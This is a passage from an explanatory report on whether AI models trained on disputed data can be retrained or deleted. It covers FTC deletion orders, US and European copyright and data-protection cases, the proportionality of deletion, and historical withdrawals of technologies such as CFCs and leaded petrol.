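The log would also help an auditor check a promised deletion, if the developer could not secretly rewrite it. Nobody can prove from the weights alone that a developer never used a document, so the auditor would have to examine how the developer produced the new weights.

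### What the new model loses

Leaving out one book makes hardly any difference to a model's abilities. A long novel might have 150,000 tokens, which is less than a millionth of a training set of a trillion tokens. The loss matters only when many people object, or when the developer has to get permission for everything in the training set.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of removing the sites that blocked crawlers, which made up 8 per cent of their collection. They trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the full collection and one on the reduced collection. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 per cent and the other averaged 42.8, so removing the sites made no measurable difference. A model trained without 1,158 news publishers as well averaged 42.6. Fan and colleagues think that republished articles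 and other sources supplied most of the same facts.

The model trained on the reduced collection did perform worse in specialised fields. It was worse at recalling the kind of facts found in tables and lists, and at resisting false statements written to mislead it. In a longer experiment, adding the blocked medical sites near the end of training raised accuracy on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent.

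Fan and colleagues did not test larger models, so it is less certain that those would show no general loss. Some of the questions were also too hard for models of the size they did test. Both models scored 32 per cent on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25, and scores that close to chance can't show much about what either model has missed.

The owners of the remaining pages had not blocked crawlers, but most of those pages were probably still under copyright. Kandpal and his co-authors set a much stricter test for their collection, the Common Pile, which contains only text that is out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. Its 30 sources include research papers, government documents, code and old books. They rejected several large sources because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to give.

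They used this text to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights. The first used 1 trillion tokens, so its computing would cost $58,000, as in the earlier example. It did better on more than half of the tests than Llama 1 and other models of similar size and training budget trained on unlicensed text. It was particularly good at science and programming but did worse on two tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second model used 2 trillion tokens and was roughly as good as Llama 2.

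This shows that a useful model does not require unlicensed text, but the Llama models in the comparison date from 2023. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the Comma models on most tests. By the formula above, training it would cost about $2.4 million, which many companies could afford. Finding that much text without using unlicensed material would be much harder. The second Comma model already repeated some sources up to 16 times, and each repetition helps less.

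Other languages have far less openly licensed text than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such collection in German, which has 154.56 billion tokens, compared with more than 2 trillion in the Common Pile. Nearly half of it comes from newspapers, mostly historical ones, and only about 0.5 per cent is scientific. A chatbot trained on this collection alone would probably answer questions about nineteenth-century politics better than questions about modern medicine.

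A company could do better than either project by paying for recent books and journalism. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a large model's training text would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages, which is at least as much as the $1.3 billion for a leading model's computing. Consent can also be unclear even when text is freely licensed. Someone who put a free licence on a blog in 2010 allowed any use of it, but may never have imagined that a company would train a chatbot on it.

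### Old abilities get cheaper

The cost of retraining the newest models keeps rising. Our World in Data estimates that, since 2010, training a notable model has taken about 4.3 times as much computation each year as the year before. But the cost of matching an older model is falling.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows with time, from 66 per cent in the first quarter after a model reaches a new level to 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

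The 13-fold figure comes from five tests of maths, science and games (Roodman, 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). For other tests and levels, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

These are prices for running a model, and training costs may fall more slowly. Qwen3 8B costs about as much to run as Comma because the two are nearly the same size, but it took about 41 times as much computation to train as the first Comma model. Developers can improve a small model by training it for longer, which lowers the price for customers but makes the model more expensive to develop. Part of the fall in prices may also come from competition, since a company can charge more while nobody else offers an equally good model.

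Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level falls only 3-fold a year. After three years, a model that cost $1.3 billion would cost about $48 million to match, so a company that lost a long dispute could rebuild its old model for less than 4 per cent of the original cost. It would seldom want to, because its competitors would be three years ahead. The money would be better spent on training its next model without the disputed data.

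The same fall in cost helps everyone else who wants to build such a model, including people who would use the disputed data again. This matters little to the novelist as long as they don't use her book. Rebuilding the model doesn't help someone who fears what it can do, because a good replacement has nearly all the same abilities, and each year more developers will be able to afford to build one.

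## Whether courts and regulators will order models deleted

A company that trained its model on a pirated novel could retrain it without the novel, but has little reason to while the old model still earns money, so a court or regulator would have to compel it. A US regulator has been ordering companies to delete models since 2019, and copyright owners now want judges to order the makers of large chatbots to delete theirs. No maker of a leading chatbot has yet had to delete one under such an order.

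### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, invented the remedy in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The firm had harvested data from Facebook users while telling them that it collected nothing that could identify them, and had trained algorithms on the data to target advertisements. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, quotes the 2019 order, which covered the data and also any algorithms or equations "that originated, in whole or in part" from it. Later orders used much the same wording:

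| Company and year | What it did, according to the FTC | What it had to destroy besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users about the data it took | Algorithms and equations derived from the data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Models developed with the photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collected children's data unlawfully through Kurbo, a weight-loss app | Models developed with the data |
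| Ring, 2023 | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Models developed from reviewing the recordings, unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Broke the children's privacy law with its education software | Models developed with the data |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | Used biased face recognition that mistook customers for criminals | Models derived from customers' photos and videos |
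| Avast, 2024 | Sold browsing data after promising to block tracking | Models and software based on the data |
| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, 2025 | Traded in people's location data | Models developed with the data |

The law firm Mintz (2024) notes that Everalbum had ninety days to comply.

The FTC did not always go this far. In 2019 it only fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, and Commissioner Rohit Chopra objected that the fine would not take away the value the data had added to YouTube's algorithm. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings to train its Alexa assistant. The order stopped Amazon from training on recordings it should have deleted, but let it keep the models it had already trained.

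These models differed from a large chatbot in ways that made deletion easier to justify. The FTC's complaints contain few technical details, but Wilf-Townsend infers that the early cases concerned specialised tools that got much or all of their value from the unlawful data. Everalbum had mixed its users' photos with public datasets, which any competitor could also obtain, so its commercial advantage probably came from the users' photos. Cambridge Analytica was already bankrupt when it received its order, so the order put no running business at risk.

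Any one source makes up a very small share of a large language model's training data. Wilf-Townsend cites a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or one part in 11 million. If OpenAI had unlawfully used a single 500-word blog post, about one part in 20 billion, the FTC's usual wording, "in whole or in part", would still cover the entire model.

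No court has tested whether the FTC may demand that a model be deleted, because the companies settled. The agency can ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this power does not let the FTC make wrongdoers hand over their profits. In *Disgorgement & Destruction*, the legal scholar Roberts (2026) gives this ruling as one reason the FTC turned to demanding that algorithms be deleted. That may explain the Weight Watchers order, but the Cambridge Analytica order came 17 months before the ruling. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling does not affect deletion orders, because they involve no money and concern only a model's future use.

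### The FTC's change of course

An FTC official once called deletion a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, according to IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy*. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regarded deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though all options remained open. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might drop the remedy.

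On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its sister company Match. The FTC alleged that in 2014 OkCupid gave the face recognition firm Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, with no formal limits on their use, and then tried to conceal it. The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle data but imposes no financial penalty, and Clarifai was not accused of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

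Clarifai says it deleted its models anyway. It certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Trahan welcomed this but said that the FTC "should have never settled for less", as quoted in PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). The outcome resembles Everalbum's but is weak evidence that companies will delete valuable models without an order. Clarifai had kept the photos for almost twelve years, and face recognition models of that age would be worth little. The public also has no confirmation of the models' deletion beyond Clarifai's own statement.

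The FTC has become more cautious about acting against generative AI. It set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and Hogan Lovells expects it to demand evidence of consumer harm before it calls such a product unfair (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). But the FTC still orders companies to delete data. In June 2026, it told an education technology company to delete data the company did not need, after a breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

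States can also seek deletion, as Texas did when it sued Meta for extracting people's biometric data and using face recognition unlawfully. Roberts notes that the case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement that left Meta's algorithms intact.

### What copyright law allows a judge to destroy

Copyright owners can seek a model's deletion in court without the FTC. Under section 503(b) of the US Copyright Act, a court that finds infringement may order the destruction of the infringing copies and of plates, moulds and other "articles by means of which such copies" may be reproduced. A judge could therefore order a model destroyed on either of two grounds. The weights might count as an infringing copy because they contain a memorised text, or the model might count as an article for making copies, like a pirate publisher's printing plates.

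The novelist in the earlier example could argue both, since the chatbot can reproduce whole pages of the book. The company would answer that a printing plate can only print one book, while its chatbot also writes code and translates letters. It might add that its filter now blocks the pages. The filter is a weaker defense for the published weights, because anyone who runs them can leave it out.

The statute permits a judge who accepts the novelist's reading to order destruction, but does not require it. Wilf-Townsend explains that courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. The judge asks whether the claimant has suffered an irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate, whether the balance of hardship between the parties favours an order, and whether the public interest does. He quotes a count by the legal scholar Pamela Samuelson, according to which four of 16 US copyright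 complaints about generative AI had explicitly asked for the destruction of models by February 2024.

### How the American cases have gone

The music publisher Concord and others sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused them a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided, because they had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. The injunction would not have removed the lyrics from existing Claude models, because the publishers had asked only that Anthropic not train future models on them.

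The judge has not yet decided whether the training was lawful. The main defence in all these cases is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics written by AI could be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output in dispute (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In November, a federal judge dismissed a separate claim over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend it (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

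Authors did better in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not (Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025)). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. It kept its models, which follows from the ruling, since the judge had found only the piracy unlawful and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books.

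The sum is similar to the estimated $1.3 billion computing cost of one of today's largest training runs. Anthropic's 2025 models would have cost much less to retrain, so its decision to pay and keep them is little evidence of whether it could have afforded to start again. The authors settled for money and the destruction of the files and gave up the chance to appeal for more.

In autumn 2026 a court ruled against Ross, an AI developer, on fair use. Ross had trained a legal research tool on someone else's editorial work (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). The tool answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions and did not write new text, so the ruling does not settle whether training chatbots on others' work is fair use. American courts had not settled that question as of 5 November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on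 AI Training*, 2026).

### The case against OpenAI in New York

The largest request to destroy models is in a group of lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, which Judge Sidney Stein is hearing in New York. The New York Times wants the court to have every language model that incorporates its work destroyed, including the GPT models, along with the training sets that contain it. If the Times won everything it asked for, OpenAI would lose its main products.

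Both sides have asked the judge to decide questions in the case without a trial, known as summary judgment. OpenAI filed its motion in the newspaper cases on 4 September 2026 (*Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026)), and the authors filed theirs the next day (*Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026)). The last replies were due on 6 November, with no hearing date set, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026). The judge had not ruled by early December. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the publishers involved claim rights in 10.8 million works.

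The US Department of Justice filed a statement in support of training on 1 September. The department argues that OpenAI copied articles to learn statistical patterns in language rather than to inform readers, and that this different purpose makes the copying highly "transformative", which favours fair use. It also warns that if developers had to pay for licences, perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford them, and that American firms would fall behind rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property.

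The statement addresses only the training of the model, and treats collecting the data and producing outputs as separate stages that may raise different legal questions. Even if Judge Stein agreed with all of it, the newspapers could still argue that OpenAI obtained their articles unlawfully or that ChatGPT repeats them to users. A finding that OpenAI obtained the articles unlawfully might lead to the destruction of stored files, as in *Bartz*. The newspapers would probably have to rely on the outputs to get an order against the models themselves under section 503(b).

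The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, opposed OpenAI's motion. It argues that training is not transformative, that knowing use of pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, and that a healthy market in licences for AI training already exists, so unpaid copying does measurable harm. The last point helps the newspapers win the case but makes it harder for them to have the models destroyed. If publishers routinely sell such licences, a court can estimate what OpenAI should have paid, and money looks like an adequate remedy. Roberts expects this to benefit OpenAI, because past offers to license the articles suggest that money could compensate for the harm.

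### The European position

Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to erase their personal data, for instance if they withdraw the consent it relied on or if it processed the data unlawfully. Americans mostly lack this right. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research. The right clearly applies to a patient's record in a training dataset, but it applies to the model's weights only if they still contain personal data.

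The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model is not necessarily anonymous just because its developer did not design it to reveal personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it, either directly or by asking it questions. National authorities have to judge this case by case.

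If the developer broke the law in training the model, under the opinion an authority can fine the developer, restrict the use of the data for a time, or order the erasure of the part of the dataset that the developer used unlawfully. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset or of the model, but it must take proportionality into account. Companies that deploy somebody else's model, such as the school's supplier, would be expected to check, as far as their role requires, whether the developer had trained it lawfully. An authority could therefore deal with the supplier's copy directly, though it would still have to find the anonymous copies.

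The main dispute in European copyright cases has been whether a model's weights are a copy of the works it was trained on. Two courts gave different answers in November 2025, a week apart.

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI* on 4 November. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability had brought an infringing copy of its photographs into the country in the form of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one, because they did not store or reproduce the photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

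On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany. The court found that two versions of GPT-4 had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts reproduced them largely intact. It held that lyrics fixed in the weights are a reproduction, and that the European exception for text and data mining does not cover them. It ordered OpenAI to stop infringing and to pay damages, but not to destroy the models. OpenAI could appeal.

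The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The Munich court had evidence that the model could repeat particular texts, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model did not store the pictures. Both rulings are consistent with the view that a model's weights are a copy of what it has memorised, but not of everything in its training data.

If an open-weight model's weights contain an illegal copy of the novel, anyone who posts or downloads them makes another illegal copy. The novelist could then sue the download site and the school's supplier as well as the developer. If the weights contain no such copy, she would have to base her case on the training or on the pages the chatbot produces.

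### Whether deleting a model is proportionate

Wilf-Townsend objects to the FTC's formula mainly because it amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. It applies regardless of how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, how much harm the model does, or whether the developer knew the data was unlawful. People often call deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", but real disgorgement takes only the profit that came from the wrongdoing.

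Deleting a model can destroy far more value than a single work contributed to it. As a rough calculation, suppose a model is worth $1 billion and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, including a novel of 150,000 tokens. If each token contributed equally, the novel would account for $15 of the model's value. Tokens do not contribute equally, and an excellent novel may teach a model more than the same amount of advertising. But even if the novel were worth a thousand times as much as average text, it would account for only $15,000 of the $1 billion that deletion would destroy.

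This would also distort lawsuits. Anyone with a page in the training data could threaten to have the whole model destroyed, and so demand a payment far above any harm they suffered. Developers might give up on useful models because no amount of care could remove the risk.

Supporters of deletion reply that fines alone let companies keep what they gained. A company that has trained a model on unlawful data no longer needs the data, so it loses little by deleting it. Wilf-Townsend accepts much of this. A fine could in theory be high enough to deter such companies, but he sees no reason to think that existing penalties are. Suppose that breaking the law brings a company $100 million and that regulators catch one offender in four. Any fine below $400 million leaves the offence profitable on average. Once the company has paid, it also has a strong reason to keep using the model, because it can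 earn more from it without further penalty.

Continuing harm is a stronger reason for deletion than past profit. If a model reveals a patient's medical history, a fine paid to the government won't stop the disclosures, but deleting the model will, at least for the copies the defendant holds. Deletion can also help people whose losses no court would express in money, such as the children whose weight and eating habits the Kurbo app recorded.

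Wilf-Townsend would therefore keep deletion as a remedy but make judges apply it in steps. A judge would first ask roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. If not, the judge would consider whether the developer knowingly broke the law, then compare the harm of leaving the model in use with the harm of destroying it, including to others who depend on it. Before ordering deletion, the judge would check whether a filter, further training or a fee for each infringing output would be enough.

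He models this on an old problem about land, in which a builder puts up a house that extends slightly onto a neighbour's plot. Courts usually let the house stand and make the builder pay if the mistake was honest, the strip is narrow, and demolition would be very expensive. They are much more willing to order demolition if the builder knew where the boundary was.

Under this test the novelist would probably not get the model deleted. Her book contributed almost nothing to the model's value, many customers use the model, and a filter can block most of the copied pages. Her best argument would be that the company knew it was using a pirate library. If the company had taken 500,000 books from that library, their authors could sue together, and Wilf-Townsend thinks a court might give their combined interests significant weight.

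A private claimant who did win a deletion order could accept payment not to enforce it. If the model is worth $1 billion to the company and its destruction is worth $10 million to the claimant, both gain from any payment between those amounts. The FTC cannot easily make such a bargain, because it would be taking money to let a company continue to profit from breaking the law. Wilf-Townsend concludes that public agencies should take extra care before ordering deletion.

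Roberts agrees that destroying a whole model would usually go too far, and wants any erasure to be causally linked to the unlawful material. Erasure should not be used to punish, in Roberts's view, because punishment requires the protections of a criminal trial. Roberts suggests that partly destroying OpenAI's models may be justified "to the extent feasible" if the company infringed the Times's copyright.

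That condition is hard to meet, because unlearning cannot yet reliably remove one source's influence from a large model. A judge who wanted the erasure to match the infringement exactly would in practice have to order retraining or accept suppression. A cheaper compromise would be to order the developer to leave the disputed works out of its next model and filter the current one until then. This would give the company little reason to regret the infringement, so the court would also need to award damages.

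### The slogan as an argument about remedies

In a lawsuit, the toothpaste argument is that the court should award damages and let the company carry on, because the model already exists and nobody can remove the data from it. This confuses removing the data, which the company cannot do, with deleting the model, which it can do but would find expensive.

OpenAI could delete the weights of a hosted model in an afternoon. If it told a judge that the model could not be undone, it would really be arguing that deletion was disproportionate to the harm. That may well be true, but the company should have to support it with figures for the model's value, the cost of retraining and the number of customers affected. In land law, "it is already built" can be a good defence for someone who made an honest mistake and a poor one for someone who knew they had no right to build.

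The claim that deployment can't be reversed is largely correct for open-weight models. Wilf-Townsend points out that a court order generally binds only the parties to the case, so an order for Meta to delete its Llama model would not reach copies that other people hold. He is unsure what should follow, because an order that leaves the harm in place achieves little, but letting a developer benefit from having spread the model so widely may also be unfair. If wide distribution protected a developer from every remedy, a company with doubts about its training data would have a reason to publish the weights quickly. Damages that increase with the number of copies would remove that incentive, though nobody could count the copies exactly.

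Claimants can use irreversibility too. American judges look first for an irreparable injury before granting an injunction, so the harder it is to remove data from a model, the stronger the case for stopping the training beforehand. The publishers in the Concord case tried this argument and failed because the judge thought money could make up for their loss. A patient whose medical history was about to be used for training would have a better chance.

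If the developer holds the only copy of a model, deletion is irreversible, and a judge who ordered it could not give the model back after being overturned on appeal. The judge could instead order the company to stop offering the model and keep a sealed copy of the weights while appeals continue. Anthropic's eighteen-day withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a company can stop and restart a service, but a suspension that lasted through years of appeals could ruin the business almost as surely as deletion.

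Delay can also weaken a deletion order. The Times sued in December 2023, and OpenAI has since removed several of its models from ChatGPT for its own reasons. An order that named only the models of 2023 would now have very little effect on the company. The newspaper's request avoids this problem by covering any model that incorporates its articles, including those trained after the lawsuit began. OpenAI could hardly claim that it used the articles in those later models by honest mistake, though it could still say that it believed the use was legal.

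## What earlier hard-to-reverse technologies show

No court order reaches every copy of a published model, so people on both sides of the argument turn to history. They are partly talking about different things, because a society can restrain a technology in at least four ways:

- it never builds the technology;
- it pauses work and resumes later;
- it withdraws the technology after wide use;
- it leaves the technology in use but brings it under rules.

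The most direct tests of the toothpaste argument are technologies that were withdrawn after wide use, because the argument is about taking something back. A weapon that nobody built is evidence that people can decline a technology, but not that they can withdraw one already in use.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, declined or abandoned a technology. He uses his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to human-level AI. He says many of the cases still need much more analysis.

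*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives several dozen examples of technologies that people abandoned or held off building. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early form of internet. For centuries nobody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Most of these technologies were never built or were dropped early by a government, and very few had millions of users.

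The research group behind AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a narrower rule. It looks for cases where someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back over harms that would not soon fall on themselves, such as risks to distant people. It has investigated three:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held people back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even the experiments |
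| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, after local protests grew into national movements |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Ethics boards, which get blamed for harm but little credit for speed |

The figures are rough. Korzekwa (2023) summarizes the same research in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* and estimates that avoiding nuclear power costs some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. He concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, particularly when regulators enforce them. For example, a drug company that had infected volunteers against the rules would have risked going out of business, not just a fine.

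Norms against researching a technology can weaken quickly. Climate scientists mostly avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent member of their field, published a paper on it. Within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

Korzekwa mainly doubts whether the people who held back were really tempted. Society would have gained a great deal from an earlier covid vaccine, but Pfizer might not have sold many more doses. Companies expect to capture much of the value of AI themselves, so a norm strong enough for vaccine trials may be too weak for chatbots.

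### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Refrigerators, spray cans and foam once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985. Such chemicals are its primary cause, as Wang, Solomon and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025). Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but governments tightened it to a complete phase-out as substitutes became available. Every country has since ratified it. By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

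If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), cites these dates from the official 2022 scientific assessment. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

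The ozone hole varies from year to year with the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, yet the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurements. Scientists quoted by NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attribute its size to an unusually powerful ring of polar wind. They estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air were still as high as in 2000.

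The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the clearest case of withdrawal after wide use, and it worked without a recall. Nobody could collect the gas that had already escaped, but it breaks down over decades, so the damage began to fade once factories stopped making more. An AI model's weights may become outdated, but they don't decay, and someone who keeps a copy can still run it in 2066.

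Cheating was also easy to detect, because escaped gas spreads through the air and a distant station can measure it without a factory owner's permission. Such monitoring revealed unreported production of CFC-11, a banned gas used in foam. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the effect on ozone had so far been very small. Recovery would be delayed by about two years if the hidden production took ten more years to end and was about six times the extra emissions, with the rest of the gas still trapped in foam.

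The protocol's exemptions may do more damage than the cheating. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products because they expected this use to decline and only 0.5 per cent to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these changes put emissions at about 19 times what negotiators would have expected if use had stayed at its 2000 level. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

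Some substitutes also turned out to be harmful. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many of the banned gases, do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down, and world production peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The system also needs continual funding and attention. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 to help developing countries comply, but couldn't agree on measures against illegal trade or on hosting new monitoring stations. Measurements of one HFC in the air still don't match what countries report. WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

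### Leaded petrol

In 1923, American filling stations began selling petrol with added lead compounds, which stop the fuel from igniting too early in an engine. Some workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. Its makers suspended sales in 1925 but resumed them in 1926 after a government committee found no reason for a ban.

The United States began to reduce the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, partly to protect health and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Most new American cars needed unleaded petrol from 1975, and filling stations sold both kinds for about two decades, so drivers of old cars could still refuel. The ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. More than 100 countries were still selling it at the start of this century, and Algeria, the last, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft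 still burn leaded fuel in many places.

The whole process took 98 years, although only a few companies made the additive and a substitute existed for most of that time. Having only a few large sellers can slow a withdrawal as well as speed it up, because they have a strong reason to resist and the money to do so. Innospec, one of the last makers, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales.

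The withdrawal still did a lot of good. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because manufacturers also stopped sealing food cans with lead. But it could not undo the harm to children who had already grown up beside busy roads, and much of the lead is still in the soil.

### Gene splicing after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk.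 The riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them from 1978 as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by altered bacteria.

This pause was short, and rules followed it. It worked partly because biologists could test the main fear, that an altered bacterium would survive and spread, without releasing one. The NIH could also enforce its guidelines easily because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money. Hardly anyone was selling products yet, so few people lost income during the pause. A pause on chatbots today would affect companies with billions of dollars in revenue and more than a billion users.

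A voluntary pause only restrains those who choose to follow it. Korzekwa cites Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. That research continued for years after Asilomar.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to Maas's essay, governments have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If each of the nine armed states accounts for one programme, between 71 and 76 per cent ended without a lasting arsenal. But the count includes programmes that governments only considered, and some of these governments may never have come close to deciding to build.

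South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, a rare case of a country giving up a working weapon. The nuclear powers as a group have kept their weapons under partial rules, and their combined stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

The first attempt to control nuclear technology, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed in 1946 that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports one explanation for the failure: the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

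The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been easier to check than to enforce. Inspectors can measure uranium and examine the plants that enrich it, and seismometers on other continents can detect a test explosion. North Korea nevertheless left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Music after Napster

Napster, which launched in June 1999, let people copy songs from each other's computers for free. The songs stayed on users' computers, but the company ran a central index of who had what, so a court could stop the service by giving orders to one firm. Napster told the judge in 2001 that its filter blocked 99.4 per cent of the songs record companies had identified. The judge said this wasn't good enough, and Napster shut down its service that July.

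Users moved to programs such as Kazaa and LimeWire, and later to BitTorrent, which did not depend on a single company's index. The American record industry sued more than 30,000 people between 2003 and 2008 but didn't stop the copying. The industry's yearly revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than half that in 2014.

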